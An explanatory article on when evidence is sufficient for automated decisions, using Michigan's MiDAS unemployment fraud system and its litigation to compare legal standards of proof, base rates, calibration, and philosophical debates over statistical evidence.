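# When an AI decision rests on enough evidence: legal, scientific and machine learning standards compared

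## What it means for a decision to rest on evidence

Evidence is sufficient for a decision when it is strong enough, by some standard, for the decision-maker to act on it. Courts, scientists and lending regulators each have such standards, mostly older than the software they now have to cover. Banks, benefit agencies and courts use programs to decide or score individual people's cases, such as whether to grant a loan, whether a benefit claim is fraudulent, or how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Many of these programs use methods from machine learning, where researchers have their own technical meanings for "sufficiency". These standards developed separately, and a decision can meet one and fail another. A benefits system in Michigan that wrongly accused over 20,000 people of fraud failed several of them.

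### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to claimants. One of its functions was to detect fraud by people who had drawn unemployment benefits, and it could take a case from first suspicion to seizing wages without staff editing the file. The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. A federal trial court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It was simple software that followed "logic trees", branching rules that the agency had written.

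In December 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, allowing ten days to reply online or fourteen on paper. The program could not distinguish a lie from a mistake. If the claimant did not reply in time, it found that she had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. If she did reply, certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she had also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

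Some of the disagreements came from the arithmetic. According to the claimants' complaint, as the same court summarised it in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), MiDAS averaged a person's income over a quarter and assigned the average to every week in it. If a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter and then loses her job, the formula assigns her $500 for every week, so her truthful report of no income in the last eight weeks looks false. The agency's finding against one plaintiff, Khadija Cole, appears to reflect this averaging, since it listed exactly $733.45 in wages for every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014. (Cole later admitted fraud in a consent judgment during her bankruptcy, so her file is better evidence about the method than about her innocence.) MiDAS also had a fault in importing data. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained, and that Government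 Technology described in *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, indicate that the system often accused people without having all the information it needed.

Many claimants heard about all this late, or said they did. The agency posted questionnaires to online accounts, which people who had stopped drawing benefits had little reason to open, or mailed them to the last address on file. An older version of the form gave facts about the allegation and warned that not responding would lead to a finding of fraud, but the new version did neither. After finding fraud, the agency sent notices that explained why it thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had lied. The notices demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and allowed 30 days for an appeal. Grant Bauserman, whom the agency billed for $19,910, protested in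 time. As the Michigan Supreme Court recounted in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015, then declared its own findings void that September.

The state's first review covered 22,427 of the automated findings and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93%, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a later, fuller review of 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap does not measure what the investigators contributed. But 44% is a very high rate for decisions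 with a person involved. One reason, the court record suggests, is that staff could decide cases by the same logic trees as the computer. The agency has since put the number of people it wrongly accused at about 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

An early federal suit led to a settlement in which the state suspended collection under the automated system and agreed to review its findings. The legislature then prohibited fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. In Bauserman's case, the Michigan Supreme Court held in July 2022 that claimants could seek damages for the alleged breach of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes someone's property. The state agreed to pay $20 million, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement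 Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records final approval on January 29, 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the class had about 3,000 members. That is far fewer people than the agency had accused, because the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to be heard.

The separate federal suit for damages went worse for the claimants. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (available on FindLaw), an appeals court held in June 2023 that two agency supervisors were immune, because the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and could appeal before they lost any money, and clearly established law did not require more. The court did not decide whether the forms themselves were constitutional, and claims against two contractors were still pending.

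These rulings mostly concern notice, hearings and who can be sued, but *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2021 ruling on FindLaw, also includes more direct statements about evidence from people outside the court. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised changing the logic trees so that fraud findings would rest on "competent material and substantial evidence", and that his advice was not followed. In September 2015 a US Labor Department official told the agency that it had to complete an investigation and give the accused person a chance to rebut the allegation before making any fraud finding. The agency replied that it could find no such limit on automation in the regulations.

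### Three questions about one decision

It helps to separate three issues here. Geskey complained about the individual files, the 93% figure describes the system, and the claimants complained about the notices.

Case evidence means the facts about a particular person or event that a decision rests on. A finding of fraud needs facts showing that the claimant received money she was not due, and further facts showing that she meant to deceive. A wage discrepancy is relevant to whether she was overpaid, but many Michigan files held little evidence of intent beyond an unanswered form.

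System evidence means the tests and records that show how reliable the deciding system is for cases of this kind. In Michigan, much of this evidence came from using the system on real claimants. The agency's director had the automatic decisions switched off because staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In February 2016, the state's auditor general reported that appeals had affirmed only 8% of the computer's fraud findings, according to the Associated Press. People with good answers to a fraud finding probably appeal more often, so 8% may understate the system's overall accuracy. The later reviews did not depend on who appealed, and their results were nearly as bad.

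Stated reasons are the agency's account of what its decision rested on, whether given to the person affected or kept on file. They can fail because they are false, or because they are true but omit what the person needs to respond. Michigan's notices had the second fault on the question of intent.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. Suppose a program that nobody has tested reads a claimant's file and reports fraud. The file contains her weekly pay slips and an email in which she boasts of hiding the job. The case evidence is ample, but there is no system evidence, so the program might simply report fraud whenever a file contains an email.

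Suppose a program with a long and accurate record on complete files decides a case in which the employer's reply never arrived. The system evidence is good, but the case evidence is missing. Current language models are prone to making decisions in similar situations. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI platforms on unemployment claims with and without the necessary facts, after giving them Colorado's unemployment law and official guidance. When facts were missing and the right answer was to wait, the standard set-up was correct only 15% of the time on average.

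The accuracy of a decision's stated reasons is separate from the quality of its evidence. In many Michigan cases, a letter reading "we found fraud because you did not return our form within ten days" would have been clear and true, but the case evidence it described would have been very poor. Conversely, a lender might refuse an applicant on a full file, using a well-tested model, and then name the wrong factor in the notice that US law requires.

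Fixing one problem therefore does not fix another. Better letters would have lowered the error rate only if they got more claimants to reply.

### The parts of a sufficiency norm

A sufficiency norm is a rule for when evidence is enough. To apply one, somebody has to decide what the claim is, what evidence counts towards it, and how strong that evidence must be. They also have to decide how serious each of the two possible errors would be, which party must produce the evidence, and what happens by default if the evidence falls short. Institutions often leave some of these choices unstated, and a programmer then makes them.

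Whether the evidence is enough depends on the claim it has to support. In Michigan, "fraud" meant both that a person had been overpaid and that they had intended to cheat. Most of the reversals in the 2017 review concerned people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not tried to cheat. The same file could contain enough evidence to ask for the money back but far too little to justify a fourfold penalty.

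The body of evidence is whatever the decision-maker may or must consider. For MiDAS, this was roughly the wage records, the claimant's own reports and the questionnaire. According to the agency's statement in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), trained staff made the decisions after August 2015 and contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information. A phone call adds only modestly to the evidence, but it can help establish intent, which a wage record can't.

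The threshold, which lawyers call the standard of proof, is how strongly the evidence must support a claim before the decision-maker treats it as proven. Some standards have rough numerical equivalents. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The worse a false accusation is compared with a missed fraud, the stronger the evidence should be. Michigan's staff seem to have reasoned this way before MiDAS. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy advising the agency, reported that staff were reluctant to find fraud because the consequences looked too punitive, and it urged the agency to reverse that culture. Their reluctance could be read as leniency, or as a sensible threshold set with the penalty in mind. CSG also recommended that the system only propose decisions, for an examiner to review.

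The question of who must produce the evidence covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for an issue to be considered at all. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party bearing it loses if the matter stays in doubt. One would expect an agency alleging fraud to carry both. But under the logic trees, a flag was enough to require the claimant to respond, and if she didn't, the default was a finding against her.

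This arrangement is somewhat defensible as a way to recover overpayments, but much less so as a way to establish intent. Civil courts enter judgment against defendants who ignore a lawsuit, and an agency with tens of thousands of flagged cases cannot pursue every case. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal damages suit, admitted to periodically deleting the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread. But silence counts against a person who knows of the accusation and the consequences of not replying, and the new questionnaire left out both. The agency could also have chosen a milder default, such as sending unanswered cases to an investigator or asking for repayment without a penalty.

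### Error rates, base rates and calibration

The probability of a claim is how likely it is, given the evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%). The base rate is the share of cases in a population for which the claim is true, before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular case. A false positive is an honest claimant whom the system flags as fraudulent, and a false negative is a fraudulent claimant whom it does not flag.

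In this invented example, a system flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. The table shows the results when two agencies each run it on 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent at one agency and 20% at the other.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 180 | 1,800 |
| Fraudulent claims missed (false negatives) | 20 | 200 |
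| Honest claims flagged (false positives) | 490 | 400 |
| Share of all claims sorted correctly | 95% | 94% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 82% |

Both columns describe the same system, with almost the same overall accuracy. Yet nearly three in four flags are wrong at the first agency, while most are right at the second. An agency therefore needs some idea of its own base rate before a vendor's accuracy figure can help it much in deciding how far to trust a flag.

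Michigan's 93% is the share of reviewed accusations that were wrong, so it corresponds to the last row of the table. People sometimes mistake such a figure for the false positive rate, which is the share of honest claimants whom a system flags (5% in the table). Calculating that rate for MiDAS would require a count of the honest claimants it did not flag, but the reviews covered only findings of fraud. For the same reason, they provide no estimate of how much fraud MiDAS missed.

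The table also shows how evidence changes a probability. At the first agency, the odds of fraud before any flag are 2 to 98. A flag is eighteen times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones (90% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds by eighteen, to 36 to 98, which is the 27% in the last row. An unanswered questionnaire can be assessed in the same way. If the form goes to an account that nobody opens any more, and 60% of honest and dishonest claimants alike fail to reply, silence multiplies the odds by one and so is not evidence of fraud. If the form reaches people and makes its purpose clear, so that only 20% of honest claimants stay silent but 60% of dishonest ones still do, silence triples the odds. The probability of fraud then rises from 27% to about 52% (assuming that a flag doesn't change how likely honest claimants, or dishonest ones, are to stay silent). Proper notice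 is usually defended as a matter of fairness to the accused, but it also determines whether their silence is evidence.

Many newer systems give a score instead of a yes or no. Such a system is calibrated if about 70% of the cases it scores at 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. At the first agency, a program that attached a score of 27% to each flag would be calibrated on those cases, while one that attached 90% would greatly overstate the probability that a flag was correct. At the second agency, the 27% score would be far too low because the base rate is higher. MiDAS gave verdicts without scores, so nobody could have checked its calibration in this sense.

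Calibration is useful system evidence because without it there is no reason to read a score as a probability. But a program that gave every claim at the first agency a score of 2% would be perfectly calibrated and still could not distinguish between claimants. A calibrated score can also come from a nearly empty file. Afane and colleagues separate how confident a model should be in its answer, given its information, from whether that information is enough to answer at all. A caseworker who sees a calibrated score of 27% and can still call the employer has good reason to do so before deciding.

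## Legal standards of proof as thresholds

A 27% chance of fraud may be a good reason to telephone an employer but is a poor reason to fine someone. Because more serious actions need stronger evidence, courts in the United States use three standards of proof. The factfinder (the jury, or the judge if there is no jury) applies the standard to the evidence. A stricter standard puts more of the risk of error on the party that has to meet it.

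### Three standards and their uses

The lowest standard, preponderance of the evidence, requires a claim to be more likely true than not. It is the default in civil cases. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a money dispute between private parties. Society has little interest in which of them wins, so the standard divides the risk of error about equally between them.

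Lawyers still argue about when a civil case should require more than the default standard, a preponderance of the evidence. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives had sued a food distributor for overtime pay, and the company replied that they were "outside salesmen", whom the law exempts. The lower courts required the company to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, but the justices unanimously held that a preponderance was enough. They listed three situations in which they had required more in civil cases: a statute demands it, the Constitution demands it, or (rarely) the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as revoking citizenship. The workers had argued for the higher standard because employers control much of the evidence and employees may be poor. The justices answered that both are also true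 in employment discrimination cases, where a preponderance is enough.

Clear and convincing evidence is the middle standard. It has no exact definition, but it requires more confidence than a preponderance and less than a criminal conviction. A state must meet it to end a parent's rights over a child or to confine someone indefinitely in a mental hospital, which was the issue in *Addington*. Frank Addington conceded that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a preponderance was too low a standard, because a wrongful commitment could injure him much more than a wrongful release could harm the state. It also rejected the criminal standard. It reasoned that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a person was both ill and likely to be dangerous, and people who needed treatment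 would go without it. The Court added that doctors and relatives would have later chances to notice a mistaken commitment.

Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) made this a constitutional requirement for every fact that makes up the offence, and extended it to children accused of acts that would be crimes if adults committed them. A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112. When the boy's lawyer objected that the evidence did not prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, the judge agreed but said, "Our statute says a preponderance and a preponderance it is." The boy faced up to six years in a training school. The Supreme Court reversed the decision.

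*Winship* is good evidence that the choice of standard can change a result, because the judge more or less admitted that it had. It is less clear how often this happens. In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court knew of no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand the three standards, and it suspected that jurors had the most trouble relating the middle one to the other two.

These cases do not settle which standard a benefit agency should have to meet before it finds fraud. According to *Addington*, some jurisdictions require clear and convincing evidence of fraud in civil cases because the accusation can ruin a reputation. But the 2025 opinion lists securities fraud and suits for civil penalties among the matters that require only a preponderance of the evidence. A legislature can write the higher standard into a benefits statute, and it has strong reason to do so when the penalty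 is four times the overpayment. None of the three standards binds a private lender deciding on a loan application, though a court would apply one if the applicant sued.

### How a judge reviews sufficiency

Weak evidence sometimes persuades a jury, so judges separately test whether the evidence is legally sufficient. The result does not depend on what any actual jury thought.

The leading criminal case is *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979). A Virginia judge had convicted a man of first-degree murder for shooting a woman. He admitted shooting her but denied planning it, and in Virginia premeditation separates first-degree from second-degree murder. At the time, federal courts reviewing such a conviction looked only for some evidence of premeditation. One court applied that test and found none, while another found some because the man had taken the time to reload and had then fired twice.

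The U.S. Supreme Court replaced the test with a stricter one. The reviewing judge takes the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, then asks whether any rational factfinder could have found every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. A scrap of relevant evidence would pass the old test, but could not rationally support a conviction. (This conviction passed the new test too.)

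Civil courts use a similar test, as the Georgetown law professor Michael Pardo explains in *What Makes Evidence Sufficient?* (2023). A judge can end a lawsuit before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the claimant under the applicable standard of proof. The judge may not discount testimony because the witness seems untrustworthy. If the evidence plausibly supports two inferences, the judge must draw the one that favours the party whose evidence is being challenged. The test therefore sets only a minimum, and in a close case a verdict for either side would stand.

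A judge could apply this test to many of Michigan's fraud findings without knowing anything about MiDAS, the program that made them. If a file contains only a wage discrepancy and an unanswered form that never mentioned fraud, a reasonable factfinder probably could not conclude, even by a preponderance of the evidence, that the claimant had lied. The test's deference to the factfinder is harder to apply to MiDAS. Judges defer to jurors because it is the jurors' job to weigh testimony and draw common-sense inferences. MiDAS did neither, so a court has less reason to defer to its findings.

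### Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

Preponderance translates easily into a probability above 0.5. The other two standards, clear and convincing evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt, have no official figures. Pardo gives 0.75 and 0.9, respectively, as examples from the academic literature. Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* (2013), mention 0.75 and 0.95, although they oppose converting the standards into probabilities.

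Decision theory offers a way to derive such numbers from the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, FP the cost of a false positive (acting on a false claim) and FN the cost of a false negative (failing to act on a true one). Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. A decision-maker who acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × FP. If she does not act, her expected cost is p × FN. Acting is cheaper when

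(1 − p) × FP < p × FN.

Adding p × FP to both sides gives FP < p × (FP + FN). Dividing by FP + FN, and then rewriting the fraction, gives the threshold:

p > FP / (FP + FN) = 1 / (1 + FN/FP).

The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, 0.75 if a false positive is three times as bad as a false negative, and about 0.91 if it is ten times as bad. Allen and Stein's figure of 0.95 corresponds to a ratio of 19 to 1.

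Judges have reasoned in a similar way, but without numbers. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Winship*, Justice John Harlan wrote that the reasonable doubt standard reflects a judgment that convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go. The threshold is 0.83 if "far worse" means five times as bad, and 0.98 if it means fifty times.

A higher threshold can reduce total harm even when it increases the number of errors. Suppose that a program gives 100 claims a calibrated score of 80%, so that 80 are fraudulent and 20 are honest. With a threshold of 50%, the agency acts on all of them and wrongly accuses 20 people. With a threshold of 91%, it acts on none and misses 80 frauds, which is four times as many errors. But if a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed fraud, the total harm falls from 200 units to 80.

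In the same example, a cost ratio of ten to one does not produce ten missed frauds for every false accusation, because the ratio of errors also depends on the mix of cases. Pardo (2026), in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, argues that courts could not set a standard of proof to produce a chosen ratio of errors anyway, because judges cannot measure precisely whether the evidence in a case meets the standard.

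Putting values on the errors is the hardest part, and the formula does not help with it. In Michigan, the agency could reclaim an overpayment without proving intent to deceive. If it missed a fraud, it could still recover the overpaid money and would lose only the penalty and whatever deterrence the penalty provided. But a person who had made an honest mistake could owe the fourfold penalty and lose her tax refund. On those facts, 0.5 looks like a reasonable threshold for repayment but much too low for the penalty.

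### The fraud flag against the three standards

At the hypothetical agency where 2% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, only 27% of flagged claims are fraudulent, so a flag alone doesn't meet even the preponderance standard. Under the formula, a flag alone would justify a finding of fraud only if missing a fraud were more than 2.7 times as bad as accusing an honest person (490 false flags divided by 180 correct ones).

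The system's sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that it flags (90% here), and its specificity is the share of honest claims that it leaves alone (95%). If the sensitivity stays the same, the system still flags 180 fraudulent claims, so whether it meets a standard depends on how many honest claims it also flags. The table shows the largest number of honest claims it could flag and still meet each standard without other evidence.

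| Standard | Threshold | Honest claimants flagged, out of 9,800 | Specificity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 0.5 | fewer than 180 | about 98.2% |
| Clear and convincing | 0.75 | fewer than 60 | about 99.4% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt, at 10 to 1 | 0.91 | fewer than 18 | about 99.8% |

An improvement from 95% to 99.8% cuts the false flags from 490 to fewer than 18.

The agency could gather more evidence instead. If a flagged claimant doesn't reply to a clear letter, the probability of dishonesty is about 52%, which barely meets the preponderance standard. Starting from the flag alone, reaching 75% takes evidence that is more than eight times as common among dishonest claimants as among honest ones, and reaching 91% takes evidence about 27 times as common. An email boasting about a hidden job could be that strong. A second program that reads the same faulty wage records would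 add almost nothing, because it would tend to flag the same honest people.

At an agency where 20% of claims are fraudulent, the same flag is right 82% of the time. It now clears the 0.75 threshold, although the evidence about the individual claimant is the same. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over whether such a figure can justify a finding against one person. Their usual example is the gatecrasher, a spectator in a crowd where most people did not pay.

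### Proof as a comparison of explanations

Some evidence scholars think that thresholds misdescribe what courts do. Pardo and Ronald Allen, a law professor at Northwestern, developed the main alternative, called relative plausibility. In it, each party offers an explanation of the evidence and the disputed events, and the factfinder compares the explanations. A party meets the preponderance standard if its explanation is the best available. For clear and convincing evidence, the explanation has to be clearly and convincingly better than its rivals. For proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the prosecution's explanation has to be the only plausible one, so a defendant can win with an explanation that is worse than the prosecution's but still plausible.

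Pardo illustrates this with *Muckler v. Buchl*, a 1967 Minnesota case. A 55-year-old woman fell down the stairs of her apartment building and died within four months. Her husband sued the owner, blaming the poor lighting. A witness who was on the stairs described how dark they were but had not seen the fall. The jury found for the husband, and the state's supreme court had to decide whether the evidence was enough. It considered other possible causes. Apart from the lighting, the evidence showed no defect in the stairs that could explain the fall. The woman had diabetes, but witnesses had seen no symptoms before she started down, and there was testimony that she never drank. The court called the case close but upheld the verdict. It used the word "probable" but never estimated a probability, and it had no data for doing so.

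Pardo argues that cases like this are a problem for the threshold account on either reading of probability. If the probabilities are objective facts about how often such evidence goes with such events, almost no trial has them. If they are a juror's own degrees of belief, a judge has no basis for calling a verdict unreasonable, because a juror may have any degree of belief. A judge can, however, examine explanations of the evidence. In *O'Laughlin v. O'Brien*, a federal appeals court found the evidence of an assault insufficient, partly because no physical evidence linked the defendant to the scene, even though there was a great deal of blood there. The prosecution's theory was that he had come to steal drug money, but the victim's purse and jewellery lay untouched in plain sight.

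The philosopher Marcello Di Bello, in *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof* (2019), defends a third option for the threshold account, under which a juror's degrees of belief must fit the known frequencies and the rest of the evidence. Di Bello concedes that this gives jurors no method beyond looking at the evidence, and that they will find it easier to judge whether a story is coherent and fits what they know. But probability is still a check on those judgments, because if the more plausible story were often the less probable one, courts would have no good reason to rely on plausibility.

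Relative plausibility is also vague where a number would be definite. Pardo complains that the law requires jurors to find for the plaintiff when her claim is more likely than not, but cannot specify when they should conclude that it is. A juror could make much the same complaint about "clearly and convincingly better". Pardo accepts that no algorithm can rank explanations, but considers the numbers' precision an illusion.

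### Two elements at 70%

The best-known test of the two accounts is the conjunction problem. In Allen and Stein's version, a plaintiff has to prove that she had a contract with the defendant and that he broke it. The two allegations are independent, and the evidence makes each 0.7 probable. Courts apply the standard of proof to each element, so she wins on both. But the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so her case as a whole is slightly more likely to be false than true.

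A finding of benefit fraud has the same structure. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the agency overpaid a claimant and, independently, a 0.7 probability that she lied to it.

| | She lied | She did not lie |
|---|---|---|
| The agency overpaid her | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| The agency did not overpay her | 0.21 | 0.09 |

With a third independent element at 0.7, the probability that all three are true falls to 0.34. In practice, overpayment and lying are probably somewhat correlated, which makes the problem milder. The probability of both can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how closely they are related.

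On the relative plausibility account, the factfinder compares the agency's whole story with the claimant's instead of multiplying the probabilities of the two elements. If she accepts the agency's story, she accepts both elements.

Defenders of probability have answered in two main ways. Edward Cheng, whose proposal Allen and Stein discuss, drops the fixed threshold and compares the probabilities of specific rival stories. In the table, fraud has a probability of 0.49, higher than any of the three alternatives, so the agency wins. Allen and Stein object that this ignores the consequences of systematically suppressing the probabilities of opposite scenarios. The objection seems right when the decision imposes a penalty. The claimant is innocent of fraud in 51 of every 100 such cases, and she loses only because the probability of her innocence is split among three explanations.

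Di Bello's preferred answer keeps the threshold but applies it to the whole story. The factfinder assesses each piece of evidence by how well it fits the complete story of fraud, and never assigns the elements separate probabilities to multiply. Di Bello claims only that if judging whole stories solves the problem for Allen and Pardo, it solves it for probability as well. If the whole story has a probability of 0.49, the agency loses, which is the better result for someone facing a penalty. But neither side has really explained why courts apply the standard to each element, since both solve the problem by looking at the case as a whole.

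One objection to a fixed threshold is that it can favor the less probable story when neither story is very likely. If the plaintiff's story is 40% probable and the defendant's is 20%, the defendant wins because the plaintiff's story falls below 50%. Di Bello replies that these probabilities only make sense relative to the possibilities that the parties have left open. If only these two stories remain open, their probabilities become 67% and 33%, and the plaintiff wins. If others remain open, there is a 60% chance that the plaintiff's story is false, so a ruling for the defendant is more likely to be correct.

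Much then depends on who decides which explanations are considered. At a trial, it is mainly the parties, and each has a reason to raise whatever the other leaves out. A claimant who never saw Michigan's questionnaire could not suggest an honest mistake, or point out that the agency had averaged her wages over weeks when she had no job. Under a purely comparative rule, fraud would easily win if no other explanation were offered, so such a rule would be dangerous in a system like Michigan's unless someone, not necessarily the claimant, had to propose innocent explanations.

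### A system that outputs only a score

Suppose that a system reports a 0.92 probability of fraud for one claimant and nothing else. On the threshold account, this could be enough for any of the three standards, if reasonable doubt is set at 0.91. But the agency would need evidence that the system is calibrated for its own claimants, not just for those of the state where the vendor tested it. The score would also have to refer to the whole legal claim. A model trained to predict overpayments estimates the probability of an overpayment, and the agency cannot use that number as the probability of intent. And if the employer has since admitted to reporting the wrong wages, 0.92 is out of date until somebody takes the admission into account. (How much evidence went into the score in the first place is a further question.)

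Some legal claims are themselves about probabilities. In *Addington*, the state's psychiatrists testified that Addington was probably dangerous. If "probably" means a risk above 50%, a well-supported risk score of 60% could be clear and convincing evidence of that claim, even though 60% is below the 75% threshold for that standard. The standard would then govern how sure the court must be that the risk is above 50%, not how high the risk must be. When the claim is that a past event such as a fraud occurred, the score itself must meet the threshold.

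On the relative plausibility account, a score of 0.92 alone proves nothing, because it doesn't come with a story of what the claimant did. Pardo argues that thought experiments in which a statistic is the only evidence are unspecified cases, with too little information to decide either way. A score of 0.99 would have the same defect. The agency would have to say that the claimant started a job on a certain date, reported no income for certain weeks and had read the question she was answering, and then explain why an honest mistake fits the evidence in her file less well. The score could support this story, but the agency would still have to provide the rest of it.

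The two demands suit different tasks. Even Allen and Stein accept that mathematical probability can help policymakers judge how well a rule performs overall, though they reject it for finding the facts of individual cases. An agency that runs one program on thousands of claims has to do both. It needs thresholds and error rates to decide whether to use the program and where to set the cut-off. It can get these more easily than a jury can, because it can investigate a random sample of flags and count how many were right. To fine a particular person, it needs an explanation that fits her file better than the innocent explanations do. The error rate matters here too, because it determines how much a flag can support that explanation. In Michigan, reviewers reversed 85% of the computer-only findings they examined, so a flag there provided very little support.

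## Whether statistics about a group can justify a finding about a person

The same fraud flag is right 82% of the time at one hypothetical agency and 27% of the time at the other, only because fraud is more common among claimants at the first. Ignoring the fraud rate would not help a flagged claimant, because the low rate at the second agency shows that the flag is too weak to justify a finding there.

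Bare statistical evidence gives only the frequency of something in a group the person belongs to. Philosophers and lawyers usually contrast it with individualized evidence, such as an eyewitness report, but they disagree about what the difference is and whether it should matter.

### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the standard example in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and the rest climbed the fence. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. They sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, just above the civil threshold. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, points out that the same argument works against every other spectator. If the organisers won every case, they would collect 1,000 fees in court on top of the 499 paid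 at the gate.

In another example, a bus injures a pedestrian on a route where the Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses, and nothing else indicates whose bus it was. Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, surveys attempts to explain why these cases are puzzling. The puzzle can be set out in four statements that are hard to accept together:

1. A civil claim meets the standard of proof if it is more likely than not.
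2. Both of these claims are more likely than not.
3. A claimant who meets the standard should win.
4. It would be wrong for either of these claimants to win.

A higher threshold does not remove the problem. Suppose 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and security footage shows that one stood aside but not which one. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet few people would convict one picked at random. A lower probability can seem good enough if it comes from a witness. Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, describes a town where two companies each run half the taxis. The victim of an accident says the taxi was red, and tests show that she identifies colours correctly 70% of the time in those conditions. That is lower than the 75% in the bus case, but courts are much more likely to accept her testimony.

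Scholars who treat proof as a comparison of explanations reject the first statement. Most of the other diagnoses involve rejecting the third statement by adding a requirement that bare statistics don't meet.

### Sensitivity and safety

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher propose that the missing quality is sensitivity, in a different sense from the sensitivity of a fraud-detection system. Evidence is sensitive in their sense if it would probably not have existed had the claim been false. Blue Bus's 75% share of the route is not sensitive, because it would be the same if another company's bus had hit the pedestrian, whereas the witness's testimony is sensitive, because the witness would probably not have called the taxi red if it had been green.

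Gardiner describes a case that doesn't fit this account. A venue sold 10 seats, but 80 people attended. A gatecrasher called Fern was the first to notice an open gate, and the others went in because they saw her do it. If Fern had stayed out, they would have too, so the statistic is sensitive to her guilt. But the police happen to pick her up without knowing that she led the others in, and their evidence against her is no better than their evidence against anyone else. Ordinary evidence can also be insensitive to guilt. The fingerprints of a victim's friend may be in the house whether or not he committed the crime.

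A more serious difficulty is that evidence for a false claim is never sensitive, since the evidence exists even though the claim is false. A judge would therefore have to know whether the defendant was guilty before she could apply the test. Enoch and his co-authors reply that good individualized evidence is typically sensitive, whereas even good statistics are not. That may be true of these kinds of evidence, but it doesn't tell a court what to do with a particular item.

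They would exclude bare statistics because people have less incentive to obey the law if their liability depends on what others do. They don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. Gardiner replies that a spectator can avoid liability by staying away from the rodeo, and that most crimes would never be investigated if the offender had not committed them, but allows that the argument has more force for offences like minor tax fraud, where the authorities will pursue somebody whatever any one person does. Automated screening of benefit claims looks like another such case, because a claimant can't lower their score by being honest if it depends on fixed traits.

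Safety is a related idea about how easily a verdict could have been wrong. It explains the rodeo case well, since a spectator who paid could easily have been the one in court. But philosophers usually count what actually happened as the nearest possibility, so a false verdict is never safe either. Ross thinks this may be too strict. If several convincing witnesses are all mistaken, the court arguably still made the right decision on the evidence it had.

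### Normic support

The philosopher Martin Smith's account can allow for reasonable mistakes. Evidence gives normic support to a claim if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. Suppose a police officer saw a spectator climb the fence, but the spectator had paid. Something unusual must have happened. Silva, in *Legal Standards of Proof*, suggests that he might have been climbing back and forth for fun. If the only evidence against him were the size of the crowd, his having paid would need no special explanation, because 499 people paid.

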